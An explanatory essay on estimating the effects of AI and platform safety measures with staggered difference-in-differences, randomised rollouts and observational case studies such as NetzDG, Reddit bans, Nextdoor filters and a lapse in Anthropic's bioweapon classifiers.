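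Hull notes that his analysis doesn't account for failures of parallel trends. His study measures how far TWFE estimates are from those of the newer estimators, and if parallel trends fails, all of these estimates can be far from the true effect.

*Causal Panel Analysis under Parallel Trends* (Chiu, Lan and colleagues, 2026) examined the parallel trends assumption by re-analysing 49 papers from three political science journals, 13 of which had staggered treatment. Newer estimators gave broadly similar results to the originals but with much more variation. A few papers showed clear signs that parallel trends had failed. Many others lacked evidence to support the assumption, and many had too little data to detect an effect once the analysis allowed for possible violations. For these papers, the choice of estimator mattered less than whether the comparison was sound.

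Disagreement between estimators can be more informative than agreement. For the useless classifier that a company launched after a one-month spike, Callaway and Sant'Anna's estimator gives an effect of −10 and imputation gives −1.7. The two estimates would be close if trends were parallel and noise were low, so a gap this large is a reason for the analyst to recheck the incident records.

Agreement with matrix completion is somewhat stronger evidence, because that method allows products to respond differently to a shared shock. But this agreement doesn't rule out errors in the measured harm rates. If a refusal update makes the detector less sensitive, all four methods can show a reduction that never happened.

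## Randomised staggered rollouts

The estimators compared so far all rely on untreated products to indicate what would have happened in the treated ones without the safety measure. A company can make this comparison valid on average by fixing how many products adopt the measure each month and choosing them at random.

Suppose two of eight products get a useless measure in the first wave. That month a jailbreak raises the harm rate of one product by 8 per 10,000 and leaves the others unchanged. If that product is in the first wave, which has a chance of 1 in 4, difference-in-differences gives 8/2 − 0 = +4. Otherwise it gives 0 − 8/6 = −1.33. Averaged over all possible draws, the estimate is

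$$\tfrac14(4) + \tfrac34(-1.33) = 0.$$

Parallel trends fails in every draw but holds on average across them. If the company had instead chosen the first wave because it expected the jailbreak, the error would have been +4 every time.

A lottery has two further benefits. The first wave represents all the products in the draw, so the estimated effect applies to the later ones too. *Efficient Estimation for Staggered Rollout Designs* (Roth and Sant'Anna, 2021) also points out that the choice between levels and logarithms threatens the validity of the comparison mainly when timing isn't random. With random dates, either scale gives a valid comparison.

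### Intervals from the lottery alone

The error of +4 or −1.33 comes entirely from the luck of the draw. Athey and Imbens (2018), in *Design-based Analysis in Difference-In-Differences Settings with Staggered Adoption*, build their intervals on that luck. They treat the harm rates each product would have had under every possible launch date as fixed numbers, so only the dates are random. With one launch date and outcomes compared after it, the variance of the estimate is

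$$\frac{S_1^2}{N_1} + \frac{S_0^2}{N_0} - \frac{S_\tau^2}{N}.$$

Across all $N$ products, $S_1^2$ is the variance of harm rates with the measure, $S_0^2$ is the variance without it, and $S_\tau^2$ is the variance of the measure's effect. $N_1$ products get the measure and $N_0$ don't. Nobody can estimate the last term, because we can't observe the same product both with and without the measure in the same month. Leaving it out makes the estimated variance too large on average, so the interval tends to be too wide.

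Athey and Imbens extend this result to TWFE with staggered dates, and show that the usual clustered standard errors are also too large in big samples. But these errors can be far too small for a company with two products in each wave, so the earlier test that reassigns the launch dates suits it better.

A lottery lets a company ensure that the start dates are random, but not that assumptions about how products behave hold, and Athey and Imbens treat the two separately. These assumptions include no anticipation, no spillover and what they call invariance to history, which means that the effect in a given month doesn't depend on how long the measure has been on.

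### What happens to the negative weights

In the invented three-product table, TWFE gave a weight of −0.1 to the classifier's effect on product A in month 4, because A had launched first. Borusyak and Hull (2023), in *Negative Weights are No Concern in Design-Based Specifications*, call this an ex-post weight. If the company had drawn lots, A would have been equally likely to launch first, launch in month 4 or never launch. Its month-4 weight before scaling would then be −1/12, 5/12 or 0 respectively, and the average of these, the ex-ante weight, is positive at 1/9.

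Borusyak and Hull prove that ex-ante weights are never negative when assignment is random and the regression has few control variables. The average estimate over all possible random assignments therefore can't show an increase in harm if the measure reduced harm in every product.

This reassurance has limits for a staggered rollout. Borusyak and Hull caution that their result may not hold with many fixed effects, and TWFE has one for every product. They also warn that negative weights return when a regression contains several treatments, and a classifier in its third month can amount to a different treatment from one in its first. Suppose its effect on any product is −2 in the first month, −5 in the second and −8 in the third. The TWFE estimate is then −2.3 for all six ways of assigning the launch dates, while the true average is −4.25. The negative weight always falls on whichever product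 has had the classifier longest, so randomising the launch order doesn't remove the error. Callaway and Sant'Anna's group-time effects avoid the problem whether or not the rollout is randomised.

### Using the months before launch

With random dates, the analyst could ignore the earlier months and simply compare treated and untreated products after launch. Difference-in-differences subtracts the whole of the earlier gap. Roth and Sant'Anna show that both are special cases of

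$$\hat\theta_\beta = (\text{gap after launch}) - \beta\,(\text{gap before launch}),$$

with $\beta$ equal to 0 or 1. When dates are random, the earlier gap is zero on average, so any fixed $\beta$ gives an unbiased estimate. The best one depends on how well earlier rates predict later ones. If the measure has the same effect on every product and rates vary equally in both months, with a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the variance is proportional to $1 + \beta^2 - 2\beta\rho$ and is smallest at $\beta = \rho$.

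| Correlation between months | Variance, after-launch gap only | Variance, difference-in-differences | Variance, best $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.19 |

The bottom row applies to harm rates that differ widely and permanently between products, and difference-in-differences is already close to the best method there. Other methods improve on it more when outcomes are erratic.

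For example, Chicago rolled out a training programme to its police officers in random order. The original study found large falls in complaints and in the use of force, but Roth and Sant'Anna found a statistical error that had inflated them. A corrected analysis with Callaway and Sant'Anna's estimator found no significant effect on complaints, but couldn't rule out a fall of up to 33%. Roth and Sant'Anna's estimator, which estimates the best $\beta$ from the data, ruled out falls larger than 13%. Across the outcomes, its standard errors were 1.4 to 8.4 times smaller than those from Callaway and Sant'Anna's estimator.

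Estimating $\beta$ requires many units for each launch date, so eight products are too few. It also requires the dates to be random. If a company deliberately launched first in products with persistently higher harm rates, a $\beta$ of 0.5 would leave half of that difference in the estimate.

### Stepped-wedge trials in medicine

Medical researchers call this kind of rollout a stepped-wedge trial when every group eventually gets the treatment. They randomise clusters, such as hospitals, to different starting dates.

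Randomising the launch order doesn't remove the need to adjust for time. *The stepped wedge cluster randomised trial*, a guide for medical researchers, explains that more clusters have the treatment late in a trial than early, so a general trend can look like an effect. Suppose eight products launch a useless measure in pairs in months 2 to 5 of a five-month trial, and every product's harm rate rises by 1 per 10,000 each month. The treated product-months fall in month 4 on average and the untreated ones in month 2. Comparing the average harm rates of the two groups would make the measure appear to raise harm by 2 per 10,000.

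Trial statisticians have faced a version of the TWFE problem too. According to *Factors affecting power in stepped wedge trials when the treatment effect varies*, they have traditionally assumed that a treatment reaches its full effect at once and keeps it. The results can be severely misleading if the effect changes with time since launch. Lee, Turner and Kenny (2025), in *Analysis of Stepped‐Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials When Treatment Effects Vary*, examine the less studied case in which the effect changes with calendar time, as a filter's effect might during an election.

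The two fields are converging. *A Generalized Difference-in-Differences Estimator* (Kennedy-Shaffer, 2024) combines two-group, two-period comparisons into one estimator for both fields, and the analyst can choose the effect to estimate. Kennedy-Shaffer applied it to a randomised trial of tuberculosis tests and to American states that started lotteries to encourage COVID-19 vaccination.

### Eight products in four waves

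A company with eight products might proceed as follows:

1. Record harm rates for three months with a fixed detector.
2. Split the products into the four with the highest rates (1 to 4) and the four with the lowest (5 to 8).
3. Shuffle each group separately and send one product from each to every wave.
4. Fix the schedule and the analysis before the first launch, and don't announce the dates to users.

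One draw could give this schedule:

| Month | Products that launch | Products with the measure | Comparison products left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 and 6 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 1 and 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 and 5 | 6 | 2 |
| 7 | 2 and 7 | 8 | 0 |

Splitting the products into two groups first prevents the most dangerous ones from all being in the same wave. It reduces the number of possible schedules from 2,520 to 576, which is still plenty for a test that reassigns the dates, provided the test reassigns them within each group. Month 7 has no comparison products, so the company can estimate effects for at most three months after launch and learns nothing directly about products 2 and 7.

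An emergency may force an early launch. If product 2, drawn for the last wave, gets the measure in month 5 because of a viral jailbreak, the analyst should still group it by its drawn date. Moving it to the month-5 cohort would bring back the bias that the lottery was meant to remove. Keeping it in the last wave makes the estimated effect smaller, because one of the comparison products now has the measure, but the company can report the early launch.

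Displacement between products can bias the estimate even when the rollout order is perfectly randomised. Suppose each of the eight products has 10,000 conversations a month, and the measure always stops 10 harmful ones in each treated product. Three of the ten users stopped in each treated product then succeed in an untreated one instead, and these users are spread evenly across the products still untreated.

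| Month (invented data) | Displaced cases | Rise in each comparison product | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 1 | −11 |
| 5 | 12 | 3 | −13 |
| 6 | 18 | 9 | −19 |

The measure appears to improve every month, but its effect on a treated product stays at −10. The company prevents only 7 harmful conversations per treated product. Randomising countries instead of products, so that the measure launches on every product in a country on the same day, would reduce this error if users switch apps more readily than countries.

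### Two trials on Nextdoor

Randomising users within one product gives a company thousands of units instead of eight. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two such trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. Each had 100,000 members, half of whom got a filter that hid offensive content.

| | First trial | Second trial |
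|---|---|---|
| Content hidden | Comments that a member had reported and a model judged likely to be voted for removal | Posts and comments that Google's Perspective API scored at 0.70 or more for toxicity |
| Start | Five waves, August to October 2022 | One rollout from 28 November 2023 |
| Countries | United States | United States, Canada, United Kingdom, Australia |
| Days compared, before and after | 30 and 30 | 60 and 60 |
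| Views of offensive content, compared with control | Comments 12% lower | Posts 95% lower, comments 70% lower |
| Offensive comments written per member, filter group | 0.008 before, 0.013 after | 0.002 before, 0.002 after |
| Offensive comments written per member, control group | 0.009 before, 0.012 after | 0.002 before, 0.002 after |

The first filter was weak because it could act only after someone reported a comment, and by then many people had often read it. The second scored content almost as soon as members posted it.

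The first trial launched in waves, but Nextdoor randomised members within each wave, so Grüning and Katsaros could estimate the filter's effect by comparing members of the same wave who did and didn't have it. They would have needed to compare one wave with another only if everyone in a wave had received the filter.

The first trial also shows how the choice of $\beta$ affects the estimate. Average views of offensive comments fell from 2.29 to 2.07 in the filter group and rose from 2.25 to 2.35 in the control group. The difference between the groups after launch is −0.28, and the difference-in-differences estimate is −0.33. Both estimates are valid, and they differ because the filter group happened to view slightly more of these comments before launch.

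Neither trial found a significant change in visits, in the amount members read or in what they wrote. The one measure that did change was the average toxicity of the comments members viewed, which fell by 4.8% in the second trial's filter group and by 2.6% in its control group (p = 0.005). With 13 such measures, a p-value that low could still arise by chance, and this measure reflects what members saw rather than how they behaved.

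The evidence on offensive writing is weaker than the size of the trials suggests. Grüning and Katsaros calculate that they could reliably detect effects of 0.02 standard deviations. But very few members write offensive comments, so an effect of that size is roughly half the average number written, and a fall of a fifth could easily have gone undetected.

Their Bayesian tests, which they present as support for no effect, used random subsamples of only 1,000 members. In the second trial, one such test favoured no effect on views of offensive comments by about ten to one, even though those views had fallen by 70%.

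The trials also randomised only what members saw. The filter hid offensive comments from readers in the filter group but not from those in the control group, whoever had written them. Members of both groups who wrote such comments therefore lost readers in the same way, so comparing the groups can't show whether losing readers discourages people from writing them.

### People who leave

A safety measure can also drive users off a platform, and the company then no longer sees them. Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, studied this on an Indian video platform with about 200 million users. For a random 2 million of them, the platform replaced its personalised feed with randomly chosen posts, while a control group of 6 million kept the usual feed. She focused on toxic posts about India's Muslim minority.

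Over a month, treated users viewed 27% fewer toxic posts, but they also spent 35% less time on the platform. Control users viewed 247 posts on average, 19 of them toxic, and treated users viewed 35 fewer posts. These averages imply that the toxic share fell only from about 7.7% to 6.5%, or by 15%. Roughly half of the drop in toxic views therefore came from people viewing fewer posts of any kind, which a harm rate per 10,000 views would not have captured.

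The average also combines a decrease for some users with an increase for others. Users who had previously seen the most toxic content viewed 49% fewer toxic posts than similar control users. Those who had seen the least viewed about 3 more than the 10 their control group saw, because random posts were more toxic than the ones they normally received.

The heaviest viewers of toxic content cut their total viewing by 23%. In a follow-up survey of more than 8,000 users, they reported spending more time on other platforms. Some of the harm may therefore have moved to those platforms, though the survey can't show how much toxic content they found there.

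Departures can also bias the comparison, since the treated users who stay may differ from the control users who stay. Kalra used Lee bounds to check this. If 90% of one group stays and 80% of the other, the analyst removes a ninth of the first group's remaining users to equalise the shares. Removing those with the highest outcomes gives one limit on the effect, and removing those with the lowest gives the other. Kalra's limits were close together, so departures had little influence on her main results.

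Spillovers between users were probably small as well. Only 1% of users got the random feed, so creators had little reason to change what they posted. Users seldom followed one another and mostly shared posts through other services such as WhatsApp.

### Difference-in-differences against a lottery

Randomised experiments can also serve as a benchmark for methods that don't use the randomisation. Picchetti used a 2008 Oregon lottery for the right to apply for Medicaid in this way. Households with more people on the lottery list had a better chance of selection, from 34% with one person to 89% with three. He compared an analysis that accounted for these chances with an ordinary difference-in-differences that ignored them.

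| Extra emergency visits a year for people who enrolled because of the lottery | Ignoring the odds | Using the known odds |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | 0.266 | 0.292 |
| Comparison after the lottery only | −0.026 | 0.245 |

The two difference-in-differences estimates differ by 0.026, about a third of the standard error of each (0.077). Without subtracting pre-lottery visits, ignoring the lottery odds would have hidden the effect completely. Larger households already visited emergency departments less often before the lottery, but their visits followed much the same trend as everyone else's.

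This evidence is encouraging, but the test was an easy one. Selection was still random among households of the same size, and household size was barely related to the trend. A company that launches a filter wherever harm is rising selects on the trend itself. The Oregon comparison also had only one period before and one after, so it doesn't test methods for staggered launches.

### The case against waiting

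One objection to a randomised rollout is that it leaves some people without a safeguard the company expects to work. Suppose each of the eight products has 100,000 conversations a month, and the measure would prevent 5 harmful ones per 10,000. Launching one pair of products each month delays the four pairs by zero, one, two and three months, or 12 product-months in total. Launching everywhere at once would prevent 600 more harmful conversations.

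An article in the *Medical Journal of Australia*, also called *The stepped wedge cluster randomised trial*, describes the same dispute in medicine. Critics argue that researchers who already believe a treatment works have little reason to randomise it. Defenders reply that the treatment may still prove ineffective or harmful. The same seems true of many filters, which might refuse someone asking for help with thoughts of self-harm. But a company should launch a fix for a known and severe danger everywhere, without randomising, because this uncertainty doesn't justify a delay.

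Often the company can't launch everywhere at once. If its engineers can handle two products a month, choosing the order at random adds nothing to the total delay, but it would prevent less harm than launching in the most dangerous products first. The company could cover those immediately and randomise the rest, though the randomisation would then provide no evidence about the effect in the most dangerous products.

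Shorter delays reduce the harm. With weekly waves, the number of harmful conversations falls from 600 to about 140. But the company then has only three weeks in which to compare products, which is too short to learn whether attackers find a way around the filter.

A small holdout keeps the measure off for perhaps 1% of users while everyone else gets it. This can continue for months, but in a large product even 1% can mean a lot of harm. If a product has 100 million conversations a month, the holdout contains a million, which is enough to measure a harm rate of 20 per 10,000 with a standard error of about 0.45 per 10,000. At the effect assumed above, it also allows 500 harmful conversations a month that the measure would have prevented. In a product with 100,000 conversations a month, the holdout would contain about two harmful ones, which is almost useless for estimating the rate. The number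 of unprotected conversations determines both the harm allowed and the precision of the estimate, so the company should choose that number first and end the holdout once it has its answer.

Consent is harder to settle. The users in Kalra's study had agreed to experiments only by accepting the platform's terms of service. This avoided the bias of studying volunteers, but it is a weak form of consent. Yale's ethics board approved the Nextdoor studies in May 2023 and October 2024, after members had been through the trials, so its review couldn't have changed how Nextdoor treated them.

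The company can also run a classifier silently before it blocks anything. It scores every conversation and records what it would have stopped, and reviewers check a sample for false alarms. Meanwhile, no user loses a harmless answer, and the company may discover that the classifier isn't ready. But the company then has a list of dangerous conversations that it allowed to continue, so it needs people to act on the most serious ones. A silent run also can't show how users react to being blocked. To find out whether they give up, try again or go elsewhere, the company has to start blocking in some places before others.

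## Observational studies of safety measures on live platforms and AI systems

A random launch order gives a fair comparison, but companies and governments rarely use one. They often introduce a safety measure everywhere on the same day, or first where harm is worst, so researchers have to look for a comparison group afterwards. Most of these observational studies concern social media, where outsiders can collect public posts from before and after a change.

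### Germany's hate speech law

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) threatened large social media platforms with fines of up to €50 million for failing to remove hateful content within 24 hours of a user's report. It became law in October 2017, and the fines applied from January 2018. Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024) estimated its effects in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*. Because the law covered all of Germany at once, they mostly compared people and places more exposed to it with those less exposed. The AfD in the table is Alternative for Germany, a far-right party.

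| Outcome | More exposed | Comparison | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of tweets about refugees | The quarter of users who were most toxic before the law | Other users | −0.073 (−0.085 to −0.061) |
| Toxicity of tweets about refugees | AfD followers | Other users | −0.018 (−0.026 to −0.010) |
| Number of people using a platform | Four covered platforms in Germany | Three uncovered platforms, and other countries | +8.1% |
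| Attacks on refugees | Municipalities with more AfD Facebook followers | Municipalities with fewer | −1% per standard deviation of followers |
| Hate crimes per 10,000 people a year | Germany | Weighted average of 21 other countries | −0.03 |

The brackets contain 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors. Toxicity is a score from 0 to 1 that Google's Perspective software gives each tweet, and it averaged 0.39 before the law. The first estimate, from 277,135 tweets posted between 2016 and 2019, is therefore a fall of about 19%.

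This largest estimate is also the easiest to doubt. Some users fell into the most toxic quarter only because they happened to post a few unusually angry tweets, and their later tweets would have been milder even without the law. This regression to the mean would produce a false drop starting exactly when the law did, because the researchers classified users by their tweets from before the law. An event-study plot would look flat up to that date and then fall, just as it would if the law had worked.

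A rough calculation suggests the error could be as large as the estimate itself. The published figures imply that the standard deviation of toxicity between tweets is about 0.22. If all users were equally toxic in the long run and each had posted 26 tweets before the law, selecting the quarter with the highest averages would produce a false drop of about 0.073. Lasting differences between real users make the error smaller, but it would be larger among users with few tweets.

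The estimate for AfD followers is only a quarter as large, and it avoids most of this problem because it groups users by whom they follow, not by how toxic their tweets were. Müller and Schwarz (2025), in *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation*, describe the law's effects as "instant". A sudden drop is evidence against slow trends as the explanation, but regression to the mean would produce an equally sudden drop.

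The comparison users were also subject to the law. If it lowered toxicity by 0.10 among the most exposed users and by 0.03 among the rest, the estimate would be −0.07, which understates both the effect on the first group and the total effect. An earlier study by Andres and Slivko (2021) used Austria as the comparison instead and also found that German AfD followers became relatively less toxic. But Austria isn't fully untreated either, because a platform may delete a post worldwide when a German user reports it for breaking the platform's own rules.

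Jiménez Durán and colleagues could also collect only tweets that Twitter had not removed, so their estimates combine the removal of hateful tweets with any change in what people wrote. The combined effect may be what matters to people reading Twitter, but it can't show whether the law changed users' behaviour. In the Nextdoor trials, a filter that hid most offensive content had no detectable effect on what members wrote.

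For the attacks on refugees, the main worry is the timing of the refugee crisis. Attacks peaked in early 2016, well before the law. If they were going to fall faster in municipalities with many AfD followers anyway, the estimated effect of the law would include part of that fall. Jiménez Durán and colleagues found that attacks followed similar trends before the law in municipalities with many and with few AfD followers. They also found an effect twice as large for attacks by several people as for attacks by one, which fits their suggestion that the law made attacks harder to organise online.

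The comparison between countries needed synthetic control because the trend in hate crimes in Germany had differed too much from the trend in other countries for difference-in-differences. For Germany, the researchers counted only violent crimes, because the country's usual figures include online hate speech and the law could have changed how much of that people reported. With 22 countries, a test that reassigns the law to each in turn can't give a p-value below 1/22, or about 0.045. The estimate for platform use also depends on a single country with the law, so anything else that made social media more popular in Germany in those years would bias it.

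### Bans and quarantines on Reddit

Reddit banned several prominent discussion communities in 2015. Grüning and Katsaros's summary of the research on these bans reports that hate speech fell among users who stayed. Such a result can mislead, because average hate speech per user also falls if the most hateful users leave and nobody changes their behaviour. Comparing each remaining user's posts from before and after the bans avoids this error, but it doesn't show what users who left are writing elsewhere.

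In *The Big Ban Theory*, Cerulli, Cima and colleagues (2026) collected data on 25 moderation actions on Reddit between 2015 and 2023, covering the three months before and after each. A banned community no longer exists, so they tracked its members in other parts of Reddit and, in some cases, on a rival site called Voat. Reddit banned the political community r/ChapoTrapHouse in June 2020. In the three months before the ban, its regular members wrote about 866,000 messages there and 1.27 million elsewhere on Reddit. In the three months after, they wrote 1.28 million elsewhere. Their posting elsewhere on Reddit barely changed, so their total on the site fell by 40%, though some members may have moved to other sites.

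The ban may not have caused all of that fall. The dataset includes only users who posted at least ten messages in the community in the three months before the ban, and people chosen for being active tend to become less active. The same rule affects the data on Reddit's quarantines, which put a warning in front of a community and make it harder to find.

| Community | Action | Change in regular users' messages there |
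|---|---|---|
| r/The_Donald | Quarantine, June 2019 | −21% |
| r/ChapoTrapHouse | Quarantine, August 2019 | −31% |
| r/Braincels | Quarantine, September 2018 | −65% |
| r/Ask_Reddit | Removal of individual posts, June 2022 | −37% |
| r/science | Removal of individual posts, June 2022 | −52% |

The number of messages fell more in r/Ask_Reddit and r/science, where only individual posts were removed, than in two of the three quarantined communities. Without a comparison group, the declines in the quarantined communities are weak evidence that quarantines reduce activity.

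Reddit quarantined r/The_Donald six weeks before r/ChapoTrapHouse, so the second community could serve as a not-yet-treated comparison for those six weeks if both groups of users were chosen by their activity in the same earlier period. The ten-message rule would bias this comparison because it selects r/The_Donald's users for being active before 26 June 2019 and r/ChapoTrapHouse's for being active between 6 May and 6 August, which includes those six weeks. Activity would therefore tend to drop in the first group but not in the second, even if the quarantine did nothing. An analyst would have to go back to the full records to choose the groups again.

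### A new rule for Community Notes

In X's Community Notes programme, volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts and rate one another's notes. In September 2022 the company, then called Twitter, tied volunteers' right to write notes to how often their ratings agreed with the final verdict on a note. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this change led people with minority views to conform.

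They measured viewpoints with the programme's own scoring model. That model has the same structure as the factor model for harm rates, but with raters instead of products and notes instead of months. The rater factor mostly separates a majority camp from a minority camp.

After the cut-off of 1 October 2022, the minority camp's share of raters fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Among 1,202 people who rated notes both before and after, the correlation between their actual ratings and those predicted from their viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The rule applied to every volunteer from the same date, so these are before-and-after comparisons. Elon Musk bought Twitter four weeks after the cut-off, and the United States held midterm elections in early November, either of which could have changed what people rated and how.

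Alimohammadi and colleagues also compared volunteers who had joined before the cut-off with those who joined in the following three months. The early group's factors moved by 0.053 more in the negative direction (p < 0.001). This resembles difference-in-differences, but neither group was untreated, since the newcomers were under the rule from their first day. Both measurements also came after the rule began, so the comparison lacks a true baseline. In addition, the scoring model penalises large factors, which pulls a rater's estimate towards zero when the rater has submitted few ratings. Newcomers' estimated factors can therefore move as they rate more notes, even if their views and behaviour don't change.

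The study measures how volunteers behave, and any effect on harm is indirect. Alimohammadi and colleagues cite earlier research that found posts get about 50% fewer reposts if a note appears within 12 hours, but less than 10% fewer if it appears after about 48 hours. If the rule delayed notes on disputed topics, misleading posts would have spread further. To estimate that effect, researchers would have needed the company to introduce the rule in some countries before others.

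### A US law on synthetic intimate images

In 2025 the Take It Down Act made it a federal crime in the United States to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. The House of Representatives passed it on 28 April, and a week later MrDeepfakes, a leading site for sexual deepfakes, shut down. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, treated the two events as a single intervention and tracked three other forums each week from November 2024 to September 2025. They named only 4chan, to avoid sending visitors to the other two.

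On each forum, the researchers compared sections for synthetic intimate images with a synthetic control, a weighted average of other pornographic sections on the same site. They then repeated the analysis as if each comparison section had been the treated one, and ranked all the sections by how far they moved away from their controls after the intervention. The p-values come from these ranks, and the method gives no confidence intervals.

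| Section | Weekly outcome | Average gap after 28 April | p-value | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes and AI | Posts | +737 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| Website A, fakes and AI | Newly active contributors | +111 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 | 0.535 | 0.023 |
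| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 | 0.167 | 0.021 |
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the intervention moved activity between sites without reducing it. They count the 4chan result as significant because its p-value is the lowest possible with ten sections. But 4chan's request board would have ranked first one time in ten even if the intervention had no effect. 4chan was also offline from 14 to 25 April, so the weeks after the vote include its recovery.

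On Website A, the number of posts began to diverge from the synthetic control in mid-March, six weeks before the vote. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users may have anticipated the law or reacted to a British online safety deadline on 16 March. Starting the analysis at that date gives a similar gap of 763 posts a week, so the gap doesn't depend on the exact start date. But the early divergence makes the cause less certain, since MrDeepfakes was still open until May.

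Displacement from MrDeepfakes also doesn't fully explain an increase this large. That site had collected about 49,000 posts in seven years, or roughly 130 a week. Website A alone gained more than five times that many a week. MrDeepfakes may have been busier towards the end, but its users would have had to post far more after moving to account for the difference.

Better and cheaper AI tools could also explain the growth. They would increase posts in sections for AI images and have little effect on other pornography, so no weighted average of the other sections could reproduce the growth. The intervention could then have reduced posts even though the estimates show an increase. If new tools would have added 1,000 posts a week to Website A without the intervention, a gap of 737 would mean that the intervention prevented about 260. The study is therefore good evidence that these sections kept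 growing, but weaker evidence about the law's effect.

On Website B, the law may have changed the measurement as well as the behaviour, because users choose their own labels. Posts labelled "Celebrities" fell while those labelled "AI-generated" rose, but Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro acknowledge that users may simply have dropped the labels that looked most incriminating. They found no sign that any of the three forums was taking images down, so their results concern the reaction to a new law before anyone visibly enforced it on those forums.

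### What AI companies publish

No published study appears to have used staggered difference-in-differences or matrix completion to estimate the effect of a safeguard on an AI system. The social media studies don't provide an example of a staggered rollout either, because NetzDG, the Community Notes rule and the Take It Down Act each took effect on a single date for everyone. AI companies launch safeguards at different times in different products, but they don't appear to publish harm rates regularly for each product.

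Companies more often publish a single before-and-after figure, such as the drop OpenAI reported after its October 2025 update on sensitive conversations. Measuring a second product that didn't get the update, with the same detector over the same weeks, would have shown how much of that drop would have happened anyway.

Companies also publish case studies of misuse. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas from fraud to biological misuse. Only one of them involved Fable or Mythos, its most capable families of models. This doesn't establish that the stronger safeguards on those models reduced misuse, because the report covers only cases that Anthropic caught, and the models differ in when they came out, who could use them and how many conversations they handled. A count of detected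 cases can also rise because detection has improved.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* shows that safeguards differ between products, as these methods require. When a user asks Fable 5 about subjects such as virology or toxicology that could be used for both medicine and weapons, a less restricted model, Opus 5, answers instead. This makes it harder to decide which product a conversation belongs to. Suppose 10 harmful conversations a month begin in Fable, and Opus gives the harmful answer in 4 of them. If the company counts those 4 under Opus, Fable's total falls by 10 and Opus's rises by 4, so difference-in-differences with Opus as the comparison product will exaggerate the safeguard's benefit. Counting each conversation under the product where the user started it avoids this problem.

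### Why the Grok sample starts too late

In December 2025, X began letting users edit photos with its chatbot Grok, and within weeks people were using it to make strangers appear undressed. On 9 January 2026, X limited image generation and editing through Grok's public account to paying subscribers. On 14 January, it announced technical restrictions meant to stop users from editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Fontana and colleagues began collecting conversations on 19 February, so their estimate that about 3% of image conversations produced sexualised images of real people applies only to the period after both changes.

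Fontana and colleagues have no rate from before 9 January to compare with the later rate of 3%. If the earlier rate was 10%, the rate fell by 7 percentage points. If it was 3%, the rate didn't change, and if it was 1%, the rate tripled. The researchers say they can't tell which of these happened.

An estimate from another source can't easily supply the missing figure. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made millions of sexualised images in the weeks after the editing feature launched. That is a count of images, while the 3% is a share of conversations, and the two studies may define "sexualised" differently. Comparing them would mix the effect of the restrictions with changes in the definition, sample and detector.

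The subscriber rule would make even a consistent series harder to interpret because it changes who can use the feature. If most of the harmless users didn't pay, the abusive share of conversations could rise while the number of abusive conversations fell. The two restrictions also came five days apart, so separating their effects would require daily data or a version of Grok that got only one restriction.

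In late 2025, Fontana and colleagues asked X for data under a provision of the EU's Digital Services Act that gives researchers access to public material on large platforms. X refused, and they eventually sampled Grok's public replies using ten of their own accounts, which probably broke X's rules. Their sample could still serve as the "before" period for a restriction that X introduced after March 2026, provided someone collected the later conversations in the same way.

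### A safeguard that was off for eleven months

Mistakes can create comparisons that nobody would plan. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports a mistake that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. The company first released models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 those classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to its models to provide training feedback. About 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of flagged conversations.

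In principle, an analyst could use the contractor platforms as an untreated comparison group for the public products. The public products got the classifiers in May 2025, and the lapse left the contractor platforms without them for another eleven months. The lapse was an accident, not a response to a low or falling harm rate on those platforms. Anthropic kept the raw transcripts, so it could run one fixed detector over every product and period.

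However, parallel trends would be hard to defend. Contractors do paid tasks, which for some included attacking the model, so their harmful requests rise and fall with the company's assignments. The public's harmful requests depend on news, new jailbreaks and the mix of users. The classifiers also launched alongside new models, so a comparison around May 2025 would need the same models on both kinds of platform to separate the effect of the classifiers from that of the new models.

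The end of the lapse allows a second comparison, with the contractor platforms as the newly treated group. The public products had already had the classifiers for eleven months by April 2026, so they are a sound comparison group only if the classifiers' effect on them had stopped changing. TWFE is unreliable for the same reason, since it uses already-treated groups as comparisons even when their effects are still changing. An internal platform that still lacked the classifiers would be a better comparison, if one existed.

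Anthropic's review gives some idea of how much harm there was to measure. A language model screened every message that a person had sent on the contractor platforms and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from deliberate tests. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have had both harmless and dangerous uses.

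This is reassuring about those contractors, but it can't show that the classifiers are unnecessary. People seeking help with weapons might be far rarer among 50,000 contractors than among the general public. The review also depends on the detector, and finding out how much it missed would require checking a sample of unflagged transcripts. The effect of a classifier is hard to estimate here because it can't much lower a count that is already close to zero. The company would learn more by looking at requests that the classifier would have blocked, which are more common, and checking whether the model's answers to them were dangerous.

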